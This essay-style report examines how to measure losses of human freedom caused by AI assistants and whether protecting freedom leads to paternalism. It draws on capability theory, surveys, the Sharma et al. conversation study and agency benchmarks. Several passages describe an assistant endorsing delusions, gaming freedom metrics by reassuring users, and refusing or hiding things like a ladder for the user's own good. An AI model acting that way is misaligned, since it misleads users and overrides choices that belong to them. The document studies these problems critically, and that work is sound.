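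Another response counts only options that everyone could use at once. John Gray objects that telephone subscribers are hardly unfree just because the network cannot carry all their calls at the same time. Matthew Kramer would say instead that the option to leave is worth less if it means trapping nine people. Schmidt replies with a variation in which the other nine are justly convicted criminals and the tenth person is innocent but must wait two hours before leaving. Trapping the criminals would be no moral burden, but for those two hours the innocent person's whole future still depends on what the others decide.

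Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could give every group its own power score, based on goals its members could achieve together. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, counting each person alone as one. Schmidt asks which groups should matter, since a person may belong to a social class, a religion, a community of hip-hop fans and the set of people with the same surname. Schmidt counts a joint activity only if it is also an option for individuals. This rule works for the older man's card games but less well for elections.

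### Losing influence while choices look intact

Suppose ten million people vote on which of two parties will govern. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, and otherwise the result is a coin toss. One person's vote then carries less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the result. The voters' individual empowerment adds up to less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit, although together they can fully determine the result, which is one bit. If elections stopped affecting what governments do, the electorate would lose that bit, but the sum of individual empowerment would barely change.

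Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence in this way without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed human work and cooperation, so they could not neglect people altogether. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI systems provide the revenue, security and administration, the government has less reason to do so. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise on laws, write them and carry them out.

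Each step can look like a gain in freedom. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, people can afford more than before. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. A measure of personal options would include the income but miss the lost bargaining power. This gradual loss of power could happen even if every AI system met its specification, so checking each assistant for harm to its own user would not reveal it.

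Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process might begin with competition from teams of people and AI assistants, which people will probably face before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more efficient but their work does not reflect their members' values, important work may drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

The evidence for the whole sequence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. This supports the idea that states listen more to people they need, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they depend on uninterrupted technological progress. Progress has continued so far, so the political steps are probably more doubtful than the technological ones.

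It is also hard to say whose loss this would be. Frank Hindriks holds that a group can be free or unfree only if it can make decisions as a group. That might include a trade union or an electorate, but not humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. On this view, people can lose control through many small delegations that are each sensible.

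Delegating a task does not by itself reduce this capacity, because people may be able to take the task back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts only a permanent loss as disempowerment, in which people keep formal authority but have no realistic way to restore their influence. That standard suits a theory of existential risk but seems too strict for a specification of harm, since a town that could not overrule its AI administrators for twenty years would have lost a great deal even if it later regained control.

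Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the institutions directly, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of widely consumed culture made by humans. These figures could get worse while every individual's option set grew, so a developer could not infer them from measures of personal freedom. The developer also could not tell from them which assistant, if any, had caused the loss.

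## Can lost freedom be measured in real people?

A person's freedom includes what they could have done, but surveys and computer logs record only what people did. If the older man read every evening last winter, the record of his evenings is the same whether or not the assistant locked the front door. A log of the lock would help, but even if the door was unlocked all winter, the log would not be enough to tell whether he could have climbed the hill.

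### Judging options by results

More than thirty years after Sen's Stanford lecture, Silva-Leander's *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom* (2011) observed that nobody had yet measured a capability set. The United Nations Development Programme publishes the two best-known statistics based on Sen's ideas, and both mainly measure what people have achieved. The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and average income. The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts a household's problems, such as an undernourished member, a child out of school or a lack of clean water.

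Achievements are a reasonable substitute for capabilities when almost everyone wants the thing being measured, such as clean water, but a poor one when people often decline it. Voter turnout would not distinguish the Amish, who support the right to vote but do not use it, from citizens who are barred from the polls. Neither index would register the locked door, because a man who stays in to read has the same schooling and income as before.

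Researchers could instead try to infer people's options from their income, health and behaviour. Silva-Leander sees a contradiction in this, because the inference requires a model of how people with given options behave, and Sen criticised standard economics partly for assuming that behaviour is so predictable. For instance, nobody could predict from the food in someone's house that they would fast for religious reasons. People also invent options that no observer would have listed. The older man might invite his card partners to his own kitchen, which would give him a fifth way to spend the evening.

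The contradiction seems less serious than Silva-Leander suggests, because an estimate does not have to predict each person's choices. Suppose that, among men in similar health, a third of those with unlocked doors go out in the evening and none of those with locked doors do. The locks are then probably taking away some of their freedom. But this is evidence about a group, so a developer would still not know whether this particular man could have reached the café.

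Drawing on Kant, Silva-Leander proposes measuring whether people achieved something valuable through their own decisions, rather than measuring their opportunities. This would be easier to observe, but it would miss the lock on any night when the man freely decided to read.

### Asking people what they can do

A more direct method is to ask people what they are able to do and be. Health economists use a short questionnaire called ICECAP-A, which asks adults about five capabilities: feeling settled and secure; having love, friendship and support; being independent; achieving and progressing; and having enjoyment and pleasure. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, the questionnaire's developers chose these capabilities after 36 interviews about what mattered in people's lives, then held 18 more to settle the wording. Each question has four possible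 answers, which for independence range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all.

Researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), using weights from a survey in which members of the British public read descriptions of lives and picked the best and worst thing about each. *Capability of well-being*, a Hungarian study, used the British weights because no others existed. Chinese researchers also used them, but after changing some of the questions. According to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, the Chinese version replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness", which a person without friends might still receive from a nurse. The same score may therefore describe different losses in Britain and China.

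Evidence of the questionnaire's consistency is easier to find than evidence of its accuracy. In *Capability well-being in mothers and fathers of autistic children*, its internal consistency was 0.86 out of 1, meaning that people who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to the others. This would also happen if the questionnaire measured general contentment rather than freedom. The instructions add to this doubt by asking people to choose the answers that best describe their quality of life at the moment. A man who has not tried his front door for weeks may sincerely answer that he is completely independent. Long deprivation may distort such answers further.

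Researchers have also used ICECAP-A to measure a loss. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* asked adults in the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands to describe their lives at the time of the survey, then during the first coronavirus restrictions in April 2020, and then before the restrictions, in February. This order was meant to keep their memories from influencing how they described the present. The restrictions resemble the locked door on a national scale. But the baseline is life in February, so the estimate combines losses caused by the restrictions with losses caused by illness and fear.

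The Oxford questionnaire for mental health, OxCAP-MH, covers more of Nussbaum's list. Its 16 questions include whether people feel safe walking alone near their homes and whether they can influence local decisions. The score is a simple sum of the answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, so a gain in one capability can offset a loss in another, which Nussbaum's theory does not allow.

The philosopher Colleen Murphy and the engineer Paolo Gardoni measure the harm of a natural disaster by the capabilities people lose, in addition to deaths and repair costs. In 2010 they proposed a Disaster Impact Index, built from statistics much as the Human Development Index is. They also distinguish the level of capability that is acceptable in the long run from a lower level that people can tolerate if the loss is temporary and reversible. A harm specification could use this distinction to treat locking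 the door during one ice storm as less serious than locking it all winter.

### How do people compare option sets?

If nobody can observe freedom directly, it is worth knowing what ordinary people mean by it. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants read about two men who needed minor surgery and whose insurance plans let them recover in different hospitals. Each hospital had one rating for staff and one for comfort, out of 100. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants decided which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall. Three of the pairs show how far the answers about freedom and quality diverged:

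| First plan | Second plan | More freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, rated 80 and 80 | One hospital, rated 60 and 60 | First 42%, second 3% | First 87%, second 3% |
| Two good hospitals | The same two, and one rated 20 and 30 | First 15%, second 55% | First 28%, second 25% |
| Three hospitals with ratings from 50 to 72 | One hospital, rated 81 and 92 | First 69%, second 24% | First 16%, second 73% |

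The remaining participants saw no difference. The first row tests Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom. A small majority (55%) agreed with it, while 42% sided with Sen, who rejects it.

Across all 15 pairs, 68% of participants judged freedom mainly by the number of options, and the plain cardinality rule was the best fit for 38%. Rules based on the preferences a person might have, including Foster's effective freedom, were the best fit for only 3%. When participants judged which plan was better, no single rule fitted more than 14% of them. Counting options seems to match the way many people use the word "freedom", though it may be naive as a theory. These people also seem to distinguish the amount of freedom from its value, as Carter does.

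Ferreira and colleagues then looked for people who value freedom for its own sake. They counted an answer as evidence of this if the participant preferred the plan with more freedom despite considering its best hospital no better than the other plan's. Among participants who had the chance to give such an answer, 85% did so at least once. Some of the extra hospitals were worse than the others in every respect, so a wish to be able to change one's mind later can't explain all of these answers.

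The figure probably overstates how many people value extra options. In the pair with the terrible hospital, about 1,660 participants met the definition, but only about 1,200 preferred the longer list. At least 450 must therefore have thought the *shorter* list was both freer and better. They may have been using "freedom" to mean quality. Participants also answered the question about freedom just before they chose which plan was better, which may have made freedom seem more important. Even if most people do value freedom for its own sake, Gustafsson could reply that they are mistaken.

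People sometimes prefer fewer options. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have tempting options removed.

### A million and a half conversations

People tell AI assistants about their decisions while they are making them, so AI companies have records that earlier researchers lacked. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model first filtered out those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest, from none to severe, for three ways the assistant might disempower the user. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

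| What might be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential | Actual distortion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | 0.01–0.1% | None |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. The rates were higher among users who treated the assistant as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it, or were vulnerable. About one conversation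 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual disempowerment because a conversation rarely reveals what a user values or does afterwards. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but no harm follows if the doctor acts as the patient would want. To find actual cases, the researchers looked for signs such as regret. Some users had sent a partner a message the assistant wrote and later complained that "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed.

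Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a lower bound, since people who regret a message may never return to the conversation, and people usually don't know when their beliefs are false. The estimates of severe potential could instead be too high. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion.

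Users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, including those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when the assistant had distorted users' judgements or actions, and the signs of this often included regret. Users may therefore give low ratings only once they have noticed the harm.

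Companies also train assistants with preference models that predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the reply it scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not much change how common disempowering replies were. This model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not counteract that preference either.

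In the same ratings data, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the assistant, the people who chose to rate it, or their willingness to confide in it may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment leaves out lost options, so they do not treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A measure of options might count that loss, at least for a sailor whose receiver can fail.

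### Testing the assistant

A benchmark avoids the problem of unobserved choices by examining the assistant's behaviour instead of the person's life. *HumanAgencyBench* sends each assistant 500 invented requests for each of six behaviours. Another language model grades the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. To test for value manipulation, for example, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant loses points for steering the user back to the money. These are the scores, as percentages, for four of the 25 models tested:

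| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 (Thinking) | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 62 | 81 | 78 | 9 |
| Avoids value manipulation | 35 | 56 | 54 | 65 |
| Corrects misinformation | 79 | 85 | 67 | 18 |
| Defers important decisions to the user | 58 | 44 | 14 | 81 |
| Encourages learning | 62 | 33 | 32 | 35 |
| Maintains social boundaries | 24 | 16 | 15 | 21 |
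| Average | 53 | 53 | 43 | 38 |

The average is a poor guide to a particular model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four at leaving decisions to the user and worst at asking what the user meant. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had the highest average of all 25, at 55%, and scored 89% for maintaining social boundaries, far above its successors.

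That behaviour also shows how much agency can differ from a count of options, because the assistant earns points by declining to become the user's romantic partner or financial adviser, which removes an option the user asked for. *HumanAgencyBench* acknowledges that some people would want the assistant to accept such roles. The grades that 468 people gave a sample of the replies matched one another even less closely than the grading model's grades matched their average.

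The newest models in that test date from August 2025. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* has results from October 2026 for ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In its tests of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 44%. Across all subjects, the figures were 69% and 53%. In one case, a user was torn between two jobs and the assistant began by recommending one of them.

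These failure rates are far higher than the rates of severe disempowerment in real conversations, partly because the benchmark tries to provoke failures and counts much milder faults. A language model plays the user for up to six turns, with instructions to persist and change tactics if the assistant resists. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of them. The benchmark's results are useful for comparing models and finding weak points, but not for estimating how many people an assistant harms.

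### Calculating what someone could do

Empowerment and goal-attainment power do not rely on anyone's answers or opinions, but both are hard to calculate outside small artificial worlds. Calculating empowerment exactly means considering every sequence of actions. With four possible actions at each step, ten steps allow about a million sequences, and a six-hour evening divided into five-minute steps allows about 2 × 10⁴³. Goal-attainment power can be calculated one state at a time, but the number of states also grows quickly. A house with 30 things that can each be on or off has more than a billion possible states.

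Developers therefore estimate empowerment, often by training a neural network to find a lower limit on the information that a person's actions carry. A lower limit may be good enough for choosing between two helpful actions, but it is risky for measuring harm, because harm is a difference between two values. Suppose the lock reduces the man's true empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58. The network might find lower limits of 1.50 bits before the lock and 1.55 bits after. Both limits are correct, but subtracting the first from the second gives a gain of 0.05 bits.

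The estimate also depends on a model of what would happen if the man acted differently, which the assistant has to learn from records that contain few such cases. Suppose he could get to the café four times out of five, while his other three evenings are certain. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, locking the door reduces his goal-attainment power by 0.28 bits. If the assistant has never seen him climb the hill and estimates his chance of success at one in ten, the measured loss is only 0.005 bits. The assistant has less data on the options he has used less, and a measure of freedom is supposed to protect unused options.

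Errors like these are accidental, but an assistant trained to improve its score may find ways to raise it without giving anyone more freedom. It could learn to reassure the man that he is independent if it is rewarded for his answers to ICECAP-A, or to discourage complaints if it is rewarded for fewer signs of regret. *HumanAgencyBench* warns developers against using its scores as targets and discourages treating them as an objective measure of agency.

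A direct trial is harder to fake. A visitor could turn up unannounced one evening and ask the man to come to the café. If the door won't open, he has lost that option, even if his questionnaire answers are perfect and the assistant's model predicts that he can leave. Such trials take time and can cover only a few options, so somebody would still have to decide which are worth checking.

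## Does protecting people's freedom lead to paternalism?

A definition of harm based on capabilities can lead to *paternalism*, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The definition protects the older man's ability to eat well, see his friends and leave the house, while leaving him free not to do any of these things. But he may also give up exercise or gamble away his savings, and an assistant that protects his options then has a reason to interfere, because these choices would leave him with fewer options later.

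### Skills that fade without use

Nussbaum wants governments to promote capabilities and leave functionings to individuals, but she allows exceptions. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, describes three. People with severe mental impairments may be unable to decide on medical treatment, so others should look after their actual health. Children must go to school so that they have choices as adults. Governments may also promote functionings on which other capabilities depend, such as health and safety. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, adds that Nussbaum would often stop adults from permanently giving up a major capability, and would prohibit voluntary slavery and drug use for this reason.

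Brune thinks functionings matter far more widely than these exceptions suggest. People learn to read, swim or keep up friendships by doing these things, and they can lose the ability by stopping. Some adults who struggle to read once learned how and then went years without practice. Brune also argues that we can't tell how far someone has developed a capability unless they use it. To check whether the man could still climb the hill, an assistant would have to get him to climb it.

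Protecting the man's freedom to spend his evenings at the café therefore requires preserving his ability to walk there, as well as leaving his door unlocked. If the assistant runs all his errands, he gradually loses that ability. To preserve it, the assistant might refuse some errands or nag him to go for a walk. Walking depends on food and sleep, so the assistant would have a reason to supervise those too. The measures from reinforcement learning also tend to encourage such interference if their time horizon is long enough, since neglecting a skill now reduces what he can achieve next year.

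In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) identifies five categories of cases in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. He argues that some of these categories tend to expand, and warns that such cases may become too common to count as exceptions. How far the categories expand depends on how high the theory sets its thresholds, how many capabilities it lists, and how it treats people who lose a capability through their own choices.

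A low threshold gives the assistant less to protect. If the man only needs to be able to reach his garden gate, pottering about the house may keep him fit enough, and the assistant can leave him alone. But it could also run errands for him until he can no longer climb the hill, and still meet the standard. A short list of protected capabilities has a similar drawback, and it does little to prevent paternalism if health is on it, because so much of what a person does affects their health.

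Holding people responsible for their choices seems more promising for a harm specification. If the man knows his legs are getting weaker and still prefers his chair, we can say that he has lost something but nobody has harmed him. This is less convincing if he stopped walking because the assistant kept offering to fetch everything. The assistant could at least tell him how its help is affecting his legs, which interferes much less than refusing to help.

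Brune concludes that Nussbaum's capability approach can hardly avoid the charge of paternalism. A theory that mainly protects external opportunities, such as the unlocked door, moves towards Rawls's theory of primary goods, while one that also protects people's skills has to promote functionings.

### Control over areas of life

Begon traces the problem of paternalism to Nussbaum's definition of a capability as the opportunity to perform a particular valuable functioning. People who do not value that functioning, or cannot perform it, may receive an opportunity that is useless to them or a treatment that implies their way of life is inferior. Begon proposes defining capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain central areas of life. People could then have a capability in full and use it in ways most others think bad.

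On this view, the man is entitled to control over his health, and he exercises that control when he decides to spend the winter in his chair. The proposal also explains why he might reasonably ask the assistant to block a gambling website, since this removes an option but may give him more control over his money. But the proposal does not settle what to do when control now conflicts with control later. If a winter in his chair leaves him barely able to walk next year, he will have less control over where he goes.

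Latkovskis (2021), in *Capabilities, Autonomy, and Education*, gives priority to one capability, autonomy, and requires opportunities to exercise it in six areas: health, politics, knowledge, relationships, self-expression and work. The aim is to equip people to live in ways they find worthwhile, without compelling them to choose well. But autonomy in this sense includes skills of judgement, so Brune's argument applies to it too. If the assistant makes all the man's decisions, he may get worse at making them. To protect his autonomy, it might have to refuse to decide for him even when he asks. Refusing would be paternalistic, but only mildly, because he could still decide whatever he likes.

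### Does removing a worthless option reduce freedom?

Suppose the assistant concludes that smoking has no value for the man and stops ordering his cigarettes. This looks like a clear case of paternalism, but there is an argument that it is not:

1. An act is paternalistic only if it reduces a person's freedom.
2. An option adds to a person's freedom only if it has value.
3. Smoking has no value for the man.
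4. Therefore, taking away his cigarettes does not reduce his freedom and is not paternalistic.

If the argument works, removing only worthless options cannot be paternalistic. A measure of freedom based on the second premise will also show no loss when those options are removed, so people who rely on it won't notice the interference.

Several of the freedom rankings work this way. Under effective freedom, losing the cigarettes doesn't reduce the man's freedom if smoking isn't his best option under any preference on the list. Under Jones and Sugden's approach, the loss doesn't reduce his freedom if no reasonable person would choose to smoke. It does reduce his freedom under the cardinality rule, and also under goal-attainment power if smoking is one of the possible goals.

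The idea behind the second premise has some support. Conly (2017), in *Paternalism, coercion and the unimportance of (some) liberties*, argues that some options have no value, so losing them is no loss. Gustafsson holds that if freedom of choice is valuable in itself, this value does not increase when people gain an option that any rational person must rank below those they already have. Both claims are about the value of options, not the amount of freedom, but a measure that defines the amount of freedom by the value of options cannot separate the two.

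Carter distinguishes the extent of a person's freedom from the value of their options. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview with Costella, he says that measures based on value can be useful but do not capture the extent of freedom, which also matters. He recalls an East German dictionary that defined freedom as "the recognition of necessity". A state could remove a great many options without reducing freedom in that sense. On Carter's view, the man loses some freedom when he loses his cigarettes, and we can then ask whether the benefit to his health justifies the loss.

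The third premise is also doubtful, because a bad option may be worth having as something to refuse. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* describes Serena Olsaretti's argument that people are best able to endorse the good things in their lives if they are free to go without them. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, makes the related point that people can express what they care about through a choice only if they could have chosen something else. A man who has given up smoking but keeps cigarettes in a drawer shows a resolve that he could not show if the assistant had thrown them away.

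London and Heidari, like Carter, in effect reject the second premise. In their model, a person's freedom in the broad sense includes every way of living open to them, so even a trivial option adds to it. If the assistant switches the man to a healthier brand of biscuit and he cares little about biscuits, he loses a little of this freedom, but the assistant breaks neither of their two conditions for permissible interactions. They can still call the switch unjustified paternalism, which they treat as a separate wrong. That verdict seems right, since the man can reasonably object that the choice was his.

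A harm specification is safer if it records every lost option before the loss is judged justified or not, because the assistant never has to justify what it did if the measure records no loss.

### The ladder

Heitzig and Potham predict that a system which increases people's long-term power will sometimes withhold things people could use to hurt themselves. Such things give people more power now but may leave them with much less later, so the system will provide them only if it estimates that people will most probably be safe. It will be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because its objective gives priority to whoever has the least power. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis, but a small example shows how it might work.

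Suppose the man asks for a ladder so that he can sort old photographs in the loft. This would give him a fifth way to spend the evening, besides cards, cooking, phoning and reading. If he falls, he will only be able to read from then on. His power is 2 bits without the ladder, about 2.32 bits with it, and 0 bits after a fall. If the assistant averages the outcomes by their probability, it will provide the ladder as long as the risk of a fall is below about 14%.

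Heitzig and Potham's formula penalises low power more heavily than a simple average does. With ξ set to 2 and the formula's two other aversion parameters set to 1, the penalty for each situation is 1 divided by the square of the number of options. The penalty is 1/16 without the ladder, 1/25 with it and 1 after a fall. The assistant therefore provides the ladder only if the risk of a fall is below about 2.3%. A technical choice about how heavily to weight bad outcomes thus reduces the risk the man may take by a factor of six.

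He might think the photographs are worth a 5% chance of a fall, but his opinion doesn't affect the calculation, because the system is designed not to form beliefs about what he wants. It would apply the same calculation to a mountaineer who asked for a rope. It also treats refusing to buy him a ladder the same as hiding one he already owns, because both leave him with the same options. Most people would consider hiding the ladder a much more serious interference.

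Withholding something dangerous is easier to defend when a person is in a crisis that is likely to pass. Someone who wants to die tonight may be glad next month that they couldn't get the means, and death would remove all their other options. But this justification depends on the person's state of mind, which the formula includes only as a probability of harm.

### When may an assistant overrule someone?

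London and Heidari give the example of two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train. The other pulls him off. London and Heidari consider this justified because it meets four conditions, the first three of which they take from earlier work by Goldman:

1. The person who intervenes knows what the other would choose after informed reflection.
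2. The other person is unaware of some fact that would change their choice.
3. There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
4. The burden of the intervention does not outweigh the risk it prevents.

Paternalism is unjustified if it fails any of these conditions. For example, the friend would fail the last one by injuring him to keep him off the train.

Suppose the man is about to leave for the café and does not know that the path has just frozen. The assistant may be right that he would stay at home if he knew, but it can tell him about the ice, so locking the door fails the third condition. If he hears the warning and still wants to go, locking the door also fails the second condition. An assistant that can talk will rarely be justified in overruling anyone, because it can usually explain the problem instead. The conditions are a much better fit for a car that brakes when its driver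 is distracted, because there is no time to explain.

Heitzig and Potham's system cannot meet the first condition because it has no beliefs about what a particular person wants. If it hid the man's ladder for his own good, this would be unjustified paternalism under London and Heidari's account, even if the system had estimated the risk accurately.

The conditions are also stricter than some of London and Heidari's own remarks suggest. They say that society can reasonably prohibit some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and that a ban meant to protect the climbers themselves must meet the criteria for justified paternalism. But many climbers know the risks, and banning them from climbing this way fails the second condition, so the ban would need another justification, such as the danger to rescuers.

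The person who sets up the assistant can be paternalistic too. London and Heidari describe someone who installs a monitoring system to keep a relative safe, although the relative cares more about privacy. If the man's daughter had the assistant lock his door for similar reasons, she would be the one overruling him, through the assistant.

### Losses that people choose

People often give up options on purpose. Someone who marries gives up the option of marrying anyone else, and a monk who vows poverty gives up many more options. This restriction is part of the point of a vow, because a promise that one could drop at any time would be little more than a plan. A measure that counts only the options the monk has lost therefore leaves out the benefit he gets from giving them up.

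Heitzig and Potham's measure partly captures the value of commitment. It favours binding promises by the assistant because people can plan around them. A person's promise to a spouse should likewise help the spouse plan, so the measure may record a gain for the spouse and a loss for the person who promised. It also gives the assistant a reason to help with a vow, because being bound by one is something a person might want to achieve. In Heitzig and Potham's model of confirmations, the assistant eventually obeys for this kind of reason. But the assistant in that model considers only the person's current power. If it also valued his future power, it would have a reason to keep asking whether he is sure.

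Now suppose the man has been gambling online and asks the assistant to block the site for three months. How it responds depends on how the developer has used the measure. The table compares a constraint that forbids the assistant to reduce his options, an objective that rewards it for raising his long-term power, and a consent rule that lets it reduce his options only if he agrees:

| Request | Constraint | Objective | Consent rule |
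|---|---|---|---|
| Block the gambling site for three months | Refuses | Blocks it if the money saved adds enough to his power | Blocks it |
| Book a climbing course | Books it | Refuses if the risk of injury is too high | Books it |
| Help him take a lifelong vow of poverty | Refuses | Probably delays and asks again | Helps him |
| Unblock the site that same night | Unblocks it | Depends on the money again | Depends on which request counts |

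The constraint treats a favour to the man as an attack on him. A broader constraint that his long-term power must never fall for any reason would be worse, because the assistant would have to stop him from taking the vow even if he did not ask for its help. London and Heidari's second condition has a milder form of the same problem. It requires that the man can still reach something at least as good as each of his best options, even when he has asked for the restriction himself. If he asks the assistant to keep the front door locked on weekday evenings so that he will finish a book, the assistant breaks the condition by agreeing.

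The objective gives the most worrying results because the man's request makes little difference. If blocking the site leaves him with enough money for other things, the assistant has a reason to block it whether or not he asks. If he has plenty of money, the assistant has a reason to leave the site open even when he begs for help.

The consent rule handles the first three requests best, but it does not settle what to do when he changes his mind at midnight. London and Heidari discuss similar cases, such as software that stops people from sending messages when drunk. One existing method makes the user solve a fairly simple maths problem first. They also imagine an older person who has an assistant cut off scam calls or block gift card purchases after a suspicious message. They consider such restrictions permissible because the person asks for them in advance, to prevent specific behaviour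 they can foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in duration and extent.

London and Heidari classify these cases as justified paternalism, but some don't meet their four conditions. The drunk man usually knows whom he is writing to, and the gambler knows the odds, so neither lacks information. Their earlier requests justify the restrictions, which makes the restrictions closer to consent than to paternalism and gives the assistant a reason to keep the gambling site blocked at midnight.

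That reason is weaker for permanent restrictions. After three months, the man can decide again about the gambling site, but a permanent block would bind him for life to a decision he made in one evening. Nussbaum's reluctance to let adults permanently sign away major capabilities has some force here. Instead of refusing, an assistant could address that concern by starting with a short block and asking him to renew it. It also should not have talked him into the request, because requiring consent doesn't protect people from an assistant that can persuade them to consent whenever it needs them to.

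## What if people have learned to want less?

People readily consent to losing what they no longer want, so a rule based on consent gives little protection to people who have learned to want less because of their circumstances. An *adaptive preference* is one that someone forms or changes because better options are unavailable.

### The fox and the widows

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable to question whether a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. If the fox does not want the grapes, a utilitarian sees no loss of welfare in keeping them from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster thought people adapt this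 way unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something they cannot have.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a real case from a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Among widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero.

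It is hard to believe that the widows were so much healthier. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) notes that families often gave women less food and medical care than men, and that some women died as a result. But the survey does not show whether the widows felt well, or felt ill and saw no point in mentioning it.

Later Indian surveys suggest that such answers depend on time and place. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) found that illness was 13% more common among older widows than older widowers in 2004, the reverse of the pattern in Singur. The two surveys covered different populations, so this does not prove that widows had become more willing to report illness. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of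 illness and disability, and found that the region where women lived affected how they perceived their health.

Sen argues that people with little hope of change learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. This saves them from constant disappointment, but it hides their deprivation from any measure based on happiness or satisfied desire. His earlier example of a cheerful disabled man showed that satisfaction can be a poor guide to how someone is doing. The widows are a stronger case, because deprivation itself may have made them complain less. A harm specification based on satisfaction could then record the least harm to the people who have been deprived longest. A measure of capabilities would instead depend on whether a widow can eat enough and see a doctor, which is one of the main arguments for the capability approach.

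Wanting less can also cause further losses. Sen describes a household as a group whose members all gain from cooperating but have to divide the gains. He argues that someone who places less value on their own well-being will tend to get a worse share. An assistant that divided a family's budget according to what each member asked for would repeat this pattern.

### Bob and the medical schools

Measures of freedom have the same problem if they depend on what people currently want. Costella gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer and can choose either. A new government then bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

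Costella compares Bob's options before and after the ban using Puppe and Xu's rule, which pools the two sets and counts how many of the pool's essential options each contains. Suppose an option is essential only if it is Bob's favourite. By his original preferences, the essential option is medicine, which he had before the ban but not after it, so he has lost freedom. By his new preferences, it is farming, which he has in both cases, so there is no loss under the rule and Bob has apparently recovered his freedom just by giving up on medicine.

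One fix is to keep using the preferences Bob had before the ban. This works for him, but not for a child who grows up after the ban and never considers medicine, or for the widows of Singur, who may have lowered their expectations long before anyone asked about their health. It would also judge harm by wishes that people have outgrown for good reasons.

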